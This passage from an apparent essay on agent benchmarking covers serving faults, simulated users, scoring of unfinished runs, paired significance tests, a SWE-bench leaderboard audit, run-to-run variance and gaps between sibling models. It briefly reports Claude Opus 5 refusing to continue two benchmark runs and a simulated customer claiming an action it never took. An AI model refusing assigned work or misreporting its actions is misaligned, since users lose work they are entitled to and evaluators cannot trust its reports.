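Open models have a further problem, because many companies serve them and some do it badly. Epoch AI's staff ran five open models through various providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and averaged four runs. Every model's score varied by provider. They found several kinds of failure:

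- Providers rejected requests because of rate limits.
- Replies came back empty or cut off before the token limit.
- Some providers allowed shorter replies than they advertised.
- A few requests timed out after ten minutes.
- Occasionally a model repeated the same text until it hit the limit.

The newer GLM-4.6 was worse affected than the established Qwen3, which is a problem because people most want scores for new models. The staff retried each question up to three times and then counted errors as wrong answers, so some of the differences reflect overloaded servers rather than worse replies. GPQA-Diamond needs only one reply per question, while an agent may need dozens, so a provider that occasionally fails could lower scores more in an agent test.

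The serving software can also break tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a program for serving open models. Moonshot's own API had produced 1,286 tool calls with no formatting errors, but the post calls the first results on vLLM "broken". Another common cause of odd scores, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, is using the wrong settings for sampling, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Moonshot's API now enforces the right settings for the model's reasoning mode.

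Signs of these faults include malformed tool calls, empty replies and an unusual mix of the codes that record why each reply ended. Evaluators should also record which provider handled each request, since some services switch providers automatically. A good precaution is to fix one provider for each run, turn off automatic switching, and check the provider's name in the records afterward, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) did for two open models.

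### A second model as user or judge

In τ-bench and its successor, the model that simulates the customer affects the agent's score. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and tried seven models as the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796.

In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer broke its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. This had little effect on GPT-5.5's score, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in those conversations. Getting information early might be more helpful to a weaker agent that tends to forget to ask.

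So far, changing the customer model seems to affect scores much more than rankings. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a new customer model raised GLM-4.5-Air's score on shop tasks from 57.0 to 80.7. On telecom tasks, however, the four agents ranked in the same order with all three customer models. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) also reports a stable order. Neither that study nor *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, found that a simulated user favored agents built on the same model. Using the same customer model for every agent is therefore probably enough for a rough ranking, but scores from tests with different customer models are not comparable.

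These faults appear in the transcripts. For example, a simulated customer may volunteer an account number in its first message, or say it has turned off airplane mode when it made no tool call to do so. When models judge the runs, evaluators can look for runs on which two judges disagree. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) leaves such runs unscored and lists them by system, so readers can see whether one system has a disproportionate number.

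### Counting runs that did not finish

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and solves 60, and a server fault cuts off 15 of the other runs. The score depends on what the evaluator does with those 15:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60/100 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 60/85 | 71% |
| Run them again | (60 + new successes)/100 | 60% to 75% |

A competing model that solves 65 of 100 tasks without any faults would win by 5 points if the evaluator counted the lost runs as failures, but would lose by almost 6 if the evaluator left them out.

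The 60% figure is right only if the model would have failed all 15 tasks. The 71% figure assumes that those tasks were as easy for the model as the other 85. That may be too generous, since longer runs are more likely to hit faults and are often on harder tasks. Rerunning the 15 tasks is better than using either figure, if the evaluator has the resources.

*SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, counts crashed and missing runs as failures and calls this conservative, though it lowers a model's score when its server is unreliable. The rule makes little difference if such runs are rare, as in *SkillsBench* (2026), which scores runtime errors as zero but had them in only 0.8% of its 9,396 runs.

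*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs faster, replaces runs that fail for outside reasons. Its records list 215 API failures and 126 infrastructure failures that did not count, alongside 768 scored runs. The results never affected which runs were scored, which matters because rerunning only the disappointing runs would give a model extra chances.

It isn't always clear whether to blame the agent or the evaluator for a failed run. *Accelerate Bench* treats running out of memory as the agent's failure, while Anthropic counted such crashes as infrastructure errors. Both are defensible, since the agent chose an approach that used a lot of memory and the evaluator set the limit. *AOS-Bench* (2026) leaves out 36 runs that stopped before grading, including two in which Claude Opus 5 refused to continue. Those two should probably count as failures, because the refusals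 were the model's own behavior. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-infrastructure work, counts any damage to the environment against the agent that caused it, so an agent can't get a retry by breaking its environment.

Timeouts are usually the agent's failure, but an agent that runs out of time may already have produced a working solution. Buchanan and colleagues grade whatever the agent left behind, and 11.8% of timed-out runs pass. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests data-science agents, marks a run that exceeds the time limit as a timeout even if the agent has already written a submission file. The treatment of timeouts also mattered in Arjmandi's comparison of harnesses.

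Evaluators sometimes drop whole tasks as well. According to Epoch AI's staff, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that scored 70% on those 477 could have scored from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, is stricter and treats an evaluation as incomplete if a task remains unavailable.

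Whatever the rule, readers need to know how many runs it affected. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports scoring 2,062 of 2,073 runs in its additional tests, a coverage rate of 99.5%. Buchanan and colleagues filtered out roughly 27% of runs as infrastructure faults when they analyzed why agents fail. If a ranking relied on data like that, the counting rule could easily affect it more than the difference between the models.

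### Equal steps, equal money or equal time

Zhu and colleagues compare a fair evaluation to a wind tunnel, which holds everything constant except the wing. Keeping settings constant works well for memory, network access and the simulated customer. It works less well for the interface, because a harness that drops every model's earlier reasoning hurts the models that rely on it. Equal budgets can similarly disadvantage models that are slower or use more tokens.

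A step limit is easy to enforce but doesn't equalize much, because one step could be a quick look at a file or the training of a scientific model. For this reason, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) limits time instead. A step limit also favors models that pack several commands into one call.

Comparing models at equal cost is closer to what a buyer cares about. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose with effort from $0.27 to $1.24, so a buyer could pay for several low-effort attempts instead of one high-effort attempt. Sun and colleagues tried a similar approach on Terminal-Bench, starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6%, and the cost fell by 17.4%. However, they used the benchmark's grader to detect failures,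 and most users have no such grader. Prices also change, so a ranking at equal cost can go out of date even if the models don't change.

Giving each model equal time suits a user who is waiting for the answer. Sun and colleagues valued waiting at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour and found that it made up more than 80% of the total cost of running GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench. That assumes the user does nothing else in the meantime, which seems unlikely for long jobs. Equal time also makes scores depend partly on server speed. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the API slowed down when it was busy, though they did not measure the effect.

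To find out what a model can do, it's better to set limits so high that they rarely matter, then report the time and money each model used. Terminal-Bench 4.0 does this for time by allowing eight hours for every task, and frontier models rarely or never reach that limit. If the comparison is meant to help someone choose a model to buy, the budget should match what the buyer would spend.

If nobody knows that budget in advance, evaluators can plot the share of tasks solved against the time or tokens allowed. Buchanan and colleagues made such a plot, in which GLM 5.1 solved a large share of tasks on a much smaller budget than the other models. GPT-5.4 also reached a high share but needed more tokens. A score at one fixed limit would not have shown that difference.

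## Testing whether a gap is larger than chance

Suppose model A solves 390 of 500 tasks and model B solves 380, in the same harness with the same settings. Before asking why A scored higher, a reader should check whether luck could explain the gap. A different set of 500 tasks of the same kind might have suited A less well. Each model might also score differently if it ran the same tasks again.

### The standard error of a pass rate

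The standard error is roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it by treating the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. For a pass rate p on n tasks, with one run of each:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

For model A, p is 0.78 and n is 500, so the standard error is 1.85 points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score covers the true pass rate about 95% of the time. For A, that interval runs from 74.4% to 81.6%.

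Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, because n is under the square root. On Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, a score of 90% has a standard error of 3.2 points with one run per task. The top five models in DeepSeek's Terminal-Bench table were within 2.4 points of each other, so their order could easily be chance.

If A and B had attempted different sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.7 points. A would then have to lead by about 5.2 points, or 26 tasks, for the gap to be unlikely to be due to chance.

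But A and B attempted the same tasks, so neither could have had an easier set. A paired test takes advantage of this by comparing the two models task by task. In Miller's notation, the variance of the gap (the square of its standard error, before dividing by n) is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same tasks, as they nearly always do, so pairing reduces the error without requiring more runs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured the benefit in 40 comparisons between small open models. In the median comparison, the unpaired test needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test to detect the same gap.

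### McNemar's test

For results that are either pass or fail, the standard paired test is McNemar's, which dates from 1947. It starts by sorting the tasks into four groups:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 350 | 40 |
| A fails | 30 | 80 |

Both models solved 350 of the tasks and both failed 80, so only the 70 discordant tasks, which one model solved and the other failed, are evidence of which is better. A solved 40 of these and B solved 30. If the models were equally good, each discordant task would be like a coin flip between them. In 70 flips, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √70, or about 8.4. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the difference must exceed 1.96 × √70, or about 16.4. Here it is 10, so these results don't establish which model is better.

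In general, if A alone solves b tasks and B alone solves c, the gap is significant when

|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c)

An exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-flip probabilities directly, gives a p-value of about 0.28 for A and B, meaning that two equally good models would split 70 discordant tasks at least this unevenly about 28% of the time.

If only 20 tasks had been discordant and A had won 15 of them, the two scores and A's 10-task lead could have been the same, but the p-value would be about 0.04. The test therefore requires the result on each task as well as the totals. Claude 2's 19-task lead over SWE-Llama in the early SWE-bench experiment also fails the test, because with about 125 discordant tasks the lead needed to be 21.9.

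*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the standard error of the gap between two models on the same tasks is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Readers can use this as a rule of thumb when a developer publishes only totals. For A and B, the rule gives 1.85 points, close to the 1.67 calculated from the discordant tasks. At scores near 78% on SWE-bench Verified, a reader can therefore treat any gap below about 3.6 points as unproven.

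McNemar's test assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified because all 500 come from 12 projects. A model that knows one project well may gain on dozens of tasks at once. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Kotawala examined a 6.6-point gap between two models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 14 subjects. Detecting the gap appeared to take 432 questions, but accounting for the grouping by subject raised the number to 13,621. Free software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library, runs both paired and grouped tests.

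### How large a gap a benchmark can detect

If A's true lead were exactly at the threshold for significance, a test would detect it only about half the time. Researchers planning a comparison usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, which they call 80% power. For this the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors rather than 1.96. If d is the share of tasks that are discordant and δ is the true gap, the number of tasks needed is approximately

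n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²

In the example, d is 0.14 and δ is 0.02, so confirming a real two-point lead would take about 2,700 tasks. The next table gives the smallest gap a comparison can detect with 80% power. The unpaired figures come from an audit in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and assume that the weaker model solves 65% of tasks. The paired figures come from the formula, assuming 14% of tasks are discordant, and are rough for the smallest benchmarks.

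| Tasks | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 points | 14 points |
| 80 | 19 points | 11 points |
| 100 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 8.2 points | 4.7 points |

Miller estimates, on slightly different assumptions, that a benchmark needs about 1,000 tasks to detect a three-point gap. Few agent benchmarks are that large, because each run can take an hour and cost several dollars.

### The audit of the SWE-bench leaderboards

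The audit, from September 2026, covers 254 submissions made to the public SWE-bench leaderboards from 2023 to 2025, so the newest models are missing. Liu and colleagues used the per-task results that SWE-bench's maintainers publish for each submission, so they did not need to run any models. Two systems tied for first on the Verified leaderboard, each solving 396 of the 500 tasks, and six more were within 14 tasks of them.

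Liu and colleagues used the exact McNemar test on each pair of neighbors in the ranking:

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Systems compared | Range of scores | Neighbors separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | top 30 | 8.8 points | 0 of 29 |
| Lite | 299 | top 30 | 21.1 points | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 points | 0 of 11 |
| Test (the full original set) | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 points | 14 of 23 |

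None of the 29 neighboring pairs in the Verified top thirty came close to a significant difference, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. The median gap between neighbors was one task. The median number of tasks that only one of the two systems solved was 61, and with that many, a gap must exceed 15 tasks to be significant. Systems up to five places apart didn't differ significantly either.

The result on the Test leaderboard is better partly because its systems are further apart, not only because it has more tasks. Its 24 systems range from 0.2% to 52.6%, and the median gap between neighbors is 42 tasks, or 1.8 points, compared with 0.2 points on Verified. No benchmark of a practical size could separate neighbors that are 0.2 points apart. The audit is therefore strong evidence against reading meaning into a one-place difference in rank, but it doesn't show that SWE-bench Verified is useless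 for distinguishing strong systems from weak ones.

Even within the top thirty, many of the larger gaps are probably real. Liu and colleagues tested each of the 435 pairs of systems separately and found significant differences in 194. About 22 pairs would differ significantly by chance even if all thirty systems were equal. After the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests, 41 pairs still differed significantly.

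Liu and colleagues suggest publishing tiers instead of ranks. They go down the list and start a new tier whenever a system differs significantly from the top system in the current one. This gives tiers of 8, 12 and 10 systems, or tiers of 19 and 11 with the Holm correction. The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, but the tiers summarize the results more accurately than thirty separate ranks.

Kotawala found a milder version of the problem on question-answering leaderboards. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between consecutively ranked models were too small to detect reliably, even with 12,032 questions.

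### Why the top systems are hard to separate

The top ten systems on Verified all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 tasks can affect their order. The top two systems got different results on only 36 tasks, and each solved 18 that the other failed.

The audit also measures what share of the weaker system's solved tasks the stronger system solved too. In the A and B example, this is 350 out of 380, or 92%. Among the 16 systems that solved at least 370 tasks, the median share was 93.5%. It would be about 77% if systems with the same scores had their successes spread at random. Because of this overlap, combining the top two systems would add little. Together they solved 414 tasks, 18 more than either did alone.

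The leaders are hard to rank because their scores are close and the discordant tasks split almost evenly between them. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nesting of one system's successes inside another's, but that seems only partly right. If the nesting were complete, every discordant task would favor the stronger system, and a lead of just six tasks would be significant.

Many of those disagreements may also be due to chance. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, ran the same coding model twice with identical settings and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. For a second model the figure was 12.7%. Typical neighbors on the Verified leaderboard disagree on 61 tasks, or 12.2% of the benchmark. Two neighbors may disagree about as often as one system disagrees with itself, though the tasks and models are different,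 so the match may be a coincidence.

Deleting the tasks that every leading system solves or fails makes the gaps look larger but no more certain. In the example, deleting the 430 tasks on which A and B agree leaves 70, of which A solves 57% and B 43%. The lead grows from 2 points to 14, but it is still 40 tasks against 30, and McNemar's test gives exactly the same result. When Liu and colleagues rescored the Verified top thirty on 209 of the more informative tasks, the range of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but they still could not separate any system from its neighbors in the ranking.

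Adding tasks helps only if one system wins clearly more of the new discordant tasks than the other. Liu and colleagues estimate that a typical pair of neighbors near the top of Verified would need about 26,000 tasks like the current ones to show a gap larger than chance. If about 11% of tasks were discordant and the better system won 60% of those, about 900 tasks would be enough.

### Failing to separate two systems does not make them equal

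The 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from −1.3 to +5.3 points, so the results are consistent with no difference and also with a five-point lead, which could matter a lot to a buyer. To show that two models are practically equal, an evaluator has to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say two points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. Liu and colleagues set no such margin, and they say that their tiers are not groups of equal models.

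Treating "not separated" as "equal" also leads to contradictions. A test may fail to separate A from B, and B from C, and still show that A is better than C. If someone has to choose between A and B on these scores alone, A is still the better guess, though a difference in price could easily outweigh A's higher score.

### Testing for model–harness interaction

Liu and colleagues used the same per-task data to test whether a harness helps some models more than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the Verified leaderboard with nine harnesses, and it solved between 168 and 317 tasks depending on the harness. That difference of 29.8 percentage points is over three times the range across the top thirty.

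A test for interaction needs two models that both appear with the same two harnesses. It subtracts one harness effect from the other:

I = [B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₁, H₂)] − [B(M₂, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂)]

The statistic I is zero when switching harness changes both models' scores equally. Liu and colleagues redrew the 500 tasks at random 100,000 times to estimate how much I could vary by chance. Six of their nine tests were significant after the Holm correction. In one test, the harness epam-ai-run beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. In two others, the order of the harnesses reversed between models. One of these compared epam-ai-run and Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

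The p-values make this evidence look stronger than it is. Only 61 of the 134 Verified submissions named a single model clearly enough to use, and each team chose and tuned its own combination of model and harness. Harnesses also change between submissions. All three cases above involve epam-ai-run, which appears three times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Sampling different tasks can't account for changes that large, so some of the apparent interaction may come from comparing different versions of the harness. Settling this would take a controlled experiment with fixed versions and repeated runs.

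### New tasks and repeated runs

Each submission in the audit has only one run per task, so the data can't separate luck in the choice of tasks from luck in the runs. An evaluator who makes K runs of each task can. In the notation used earlier, pᵢ is the chance that a system solves task i in one run. The standard error of its average score is then

SE = √[(V + R/K)/n]

V is the variance of pᵢ across tasks, and R is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is largest when pᵢ is near 1/2 on many tasks. With one run per task, V + R equals p(1 − p), so the formula is the same as before. More runs shrink R/K but leave V unchanged. In one of Miller's examples, V is 1/12 and R is 1/6, so two runs per task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

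For a gap between models, V is the variance across tasks in the difference between their chances of success. It is often small because the same tasks are hard for similar models. Wang found that random variation between runs usually contributes more to the uncertainty of a gap than the choice of tasks does, so extra runs can reduce that uncertainty considerably. In Miller's hypothetical benchmark of 198 tasks, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. The evaluator should average the runs for each task, then compare the models task by task. Treating ten runs of 500 tasks as 5,000 separate tasks would make the result look far too certain.

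Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures (a setting for how randomly the model picks its next token), for a total of 60,000 attempts at individual tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs of the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which should make the model always pick the likeliest token, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token ranks as likeliest.

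A difference of one word can determine whether a run solves its task. On a task from Django, a Python web framework, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

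Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the benchmark per system, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. These figures account only for random variation between runs. With enough runs, an evaluator can be sure that system A beats system B on these 500 tasks but still not know whether it would do so on 500 similar ones.

Wang illustrates this with two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and never change their answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun would show the same two-point lead, so error bars based only on reruns would be zero. But each score has a standard error of five points as a measure of the model's ability on such questions. Wang criticizes the Terminal-Bench paper for using error bars based only on reruns. These are appropriate only if the reader cares about the particular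 tasks in the test, as a company might if its test set were the list of jobs it needed done.

Repeated runs are becoming more common. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five runs of each task.

### Success on every attempt

Repeated runs also measure how dependable an agent is. Suppose two agents both have a pass rate of 60%, but one always solves the same 60% of tasks, while the other has a 60% chance of solving each task. The first agent has a pass^5 (success on all five attempts) of 60%, and the second only 8%. On pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts), the first scores 60% and the second 99%. Pass^k is the better guide when the agent works unsupervised, and pass@k is better when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one.

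Real agents fall between these extremes. DeepSWE-Preview, a coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and scheduling problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code solved 47 of 107 tasks in at least one of three runs but only 14 in all three. An agent's overall score can stay steady even when its results on individual tasks vary. When *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one agent's evaluation five times, the agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

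Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat consistency as a separate property from accuracy. They ran 15 models five times on each of GAIA's 165 tasks and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with one harness for each benchmark. For each task they calculated

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. An airline agent that approves the same refund request three times and denies it twice would score 0.04, even if its average accuracy looked acceptable.

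With so few runs, the score is slightly too high, since an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 rather than 0. An earlier version scored too low because, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, it gave zero to every task on which the five runs did not all have the same result.

Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency had improved much less than accuracy over two years of new models, and that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. But an agent can also score high on consistency by failing every time. On Princeton's tracker, the most accurate agent succeeds 80.0% of the time and has a consistency of 0.85, while the least accurate succeeds 16.7% of the time and has a consistency of 0.80. Pass^k gives no credit for consistent failure. The τ-bench part has only 26 tasks, so small differences between models on either measure could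 still be due to chance.

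## Finding why two models from one developer differ

A gap between two models that is too large to be due to chance still needs an explanation. Comparing sibling models, which come from one developer but differ in size, generation or specialization, is a good way to look for one because they probably share much of their training data and often a native harness. However, the gap between two siblings can be 12 points in one harness and only 4 in another.

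### Recent gaps between siblings

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) leaderboard runs nearly every model in Terminus 2, on the same 89 tasks. These are some of its results as of October 1, 2026:

| Developer | Higher-scoring sibling | Lower-scoring sibling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, 87.6% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 83.1% | 4.5 points |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, 84.6% | Claude Sonnet 5, 74.5% | 10.1 points |
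| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% | GPT-6 Luna, 73.0% | 14.2 points |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 85.8% | GPT-5.6 Terra, 77.5% | 8.2 points |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 81.3% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 77.5% | 3.7 points |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 74.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, 50.2% | 24.0 points |

There are 89 tasks and the scores are all multiples of 1/267, so Vals AI probably ran each task three times. It doesn't state the reasoning effort for most models. With so few tasks, a gap below about 7 points could easily be chance, so the table is weak evidence that Opus 5.5 is better than Sonnet 5.5. The two are also close on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* leaderboard, at 64.8% (±3.1) and 61.8% (±2.9), where both ran in Claude Code at maximum effort.

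A model's name and age are poor predictors of its score. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Terra at about a tenth of the cost. The newer GPT-6 Luna scored 6 points lower than GPT-5.6 Luna.

Gaps can also grow when tasks get harder. In Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (83.1% to 78.9%) and by 12.7 points on the 74 harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 3.0 (33.8% to 21.1%). Many of the older tasks were probably too easy to separate the two models.

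The gap between two models can also depend on how their work is graded. Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI, reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate that also takes account of design quality. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 beat Sonnet 5 by 7.6 points on the tasteful rate but by only 0.3 on the basic rate. The two models produce working code about equally often, so someone looking for the cause of the 7.6-point gap should look at how they design their code.

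Two models from one developer may score almost the same on tests that ask for a single answer and still differ as agents. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, compared saved versions of one model from different points in its training. Over the last third of each of three training stages, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.2, 4.4 and 1.1 points, while its average on conventional tests of knowledge, math, reasoning and code moved by at most 0.25 points. In another stage, which added question-and-answer data, the conventional average rose by 2.3 points and the SWE-bench score by only 0.7.

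### Possible causes

Developers of closed models disclose little about size or training, so outsiders mostly have to infer how these contribute to a gap. Effort, context limits and the harness are easier to study because an evaluator can often change them and rerun the test.

The most obvious possible cause is size, since a smaller model may know less and keep track of fewer things at once. Developers may also make small models by distillation, which trains them to imitate a larger model's output. A distilled model might copy the larger model's usual actions but recover poorly from its own mistakes, because the larger model's runs contain few examples of them. This is speculative for any particular product, but an evaluator could test it by inserting the same error into both models' runs and seeing which recovers.

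Open models provide better evidence because their sizes are public. Qin and colleagues found that in the SWE-agent harness, Qwen3.5-35B solved 34.2% of SWE-bench Verified and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.9%. But Qwen3-30B, from the previous generation, solved only 7.4%, so the newer 9B model beat an older one more than three times its size. Size is also ambiguous here, because the 35B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. These were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the gaps between finished products may be different.

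The same study has some of the best evidence on agent training. Qin and colleagues' own model solved 10.2% of tasks after its second training stage and 27.3% after the third, which was the first to include recorded agent runs in the training data. The model could already use tools before the third stage, and 97% of its tool calls were valid. After that stage, it edited and tested code more often, and the share of runs that ended with a usable code change rose from 36% to 64%.

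The third stage also extended the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, which could explain some of the gain. Later stages extended it to 256,000 and added only 3.4 points, so the recorded runs may have mattered more. But the first extension could have helped more than the later ones, especially since the test allowed only 30 steps. Separating the two causes would require comparing two copies of the model that differ only in whether they trained on recorded runs.

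Two models that would score the same at equal reasoning effort can score differently at their default settings. In a chart that Simon Willison reproduced in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 75.6% in the same harness. The chart labels Opus 4.5 as using high reasoning but doesn't state an effort level for Opus 4.6. The gap is six tasks out of 500, so chance could explain it as easily as a difference in effort.

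To separate the effect of reasoning effort from other differences between the two models, evaluators can run both at several effort levels. More effort won't necessarily help the weaker model, since Kapoor and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons.

Token counts also suggest that the weaker model doesn't usually fail because of low effort or stopping early. In Vals AI's tests, the weaker model in each pair used more than twice as many tokens per task. Sonnet 5 used about 860,000 and Opus 5 about 415,000, while GPT-6 Luna used 805,000 and GPT-6 Astra 292,000. These totals probably include context that the model rereads on each call, so they don't directly measure reasoning.

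Usable context length matters mainly in long runs. A model may accept 200,000 tokens but start to lose track of earlier details well before that limit. If usable context explains the gap between the two models, the gap should be larger on tasks that need long runs and shrink when the harness keeps the history short. The more obvious cases can be seen in the logs, such as Sonnet 5's outputs that exceeded the maximum length on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

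The cause with the clearest evidence is fit with the harness's tools. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives results for three OpenAI siblings on 731 coding tasks, all at extra-high effort. CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, ran them in Terminus 2, where the model has only a command line, and in OpenAI's own Codex:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex | Gain in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |
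| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |

GPT-5.4 led its smaller versions by 12 to 13 points in Terminus 2, but by only 3 to 4 in Codex, the harness that OpenAI built for these models. By the rule of thumb that a gap between two scores has about the same standard error as a single score, its lead over the mini version shrank by about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck.

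It's less clear why. The small models may have trained heavily on Codex's tools and never learned to work without them, or Codex may make the work easier, which helps weaker models more. A third harness with similar tools under different names could help distinguish these explanations. If familiarity is the cause, the small models should do badly there too, and their logs should contain more malformed calls.

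Codex's advantage doesn't appear in every setup. Vals AI measured GPT-5.5 at 76.4% in Terminus 2 and 57.3% in Codex. On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, the same model scored 78.2% in Terminus 2 and 83.4% in Codex. Vals AI's Codex runs took less than half as long as its Terminus 2 runs, so they may have used a lower effort setting. Simple differences like this are worth ruling out before attributing a gap to the tool format.

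### How small differences compound

Siblings that are almost equally good at each step can get very different scores on long tasks. Suppose that a task takes n steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the run. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is pⁿ. For a 50-step task:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

A one-point difference per step produces a 24-point difference in the final score. On a single-step test, the two models would score nearly the same.

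Real agents often notice a mistake and fix it. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the model repairs. The chance of success becomes

[1 − e(1 − r)]ⁿ

which gives the following results over 50 steps:

| Errors repaired | Success with 1% errors | Success with 2% errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 36% | 24 points |
| Half | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
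| 90% | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

A model that makes twice as many errors as another but repairs half of them does as well as the other would with no repairs. If the more accurate model also repairs a larger share of its errors, the gap between them grows further. A model with a 1% error rate that repairs 90% of its errors succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 61% for a model with a 2% error rate that repairs half.

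This formula explains how a large gap could arise, but it describes actual runs poorly. MiMo-V2.5-Base, another model that Qin and colleagues tested, solved 37.7% of SWE-bench Verified on an average attempt. If every task were equally hard and failures were independent, it would be expected to solve about 0.2 of the 500 tasks in all eight of its runs (500 × 0.377⁸), but it solved 82. Some tasks are well within a model's ability and others far beyond it, so part of any gap between two models from one developer comes from tasks that one of them can't do at all, however careful it is.

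Errors aren't independent within a run either. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o 30 times on a task that required fetching pages of trade data. In every run, the model first requested page 0 from a service that counts from page 1, and the service rejected the request. In 14 runs the model tried page 1 after three or four rejections and solved the task. In the other 16 it repeated the same request four to nine times, then submitted an empty result. The error message carried a flag that encouraged retrying, which gave the model some reason to repeat the request, but an identical request could not succeed.

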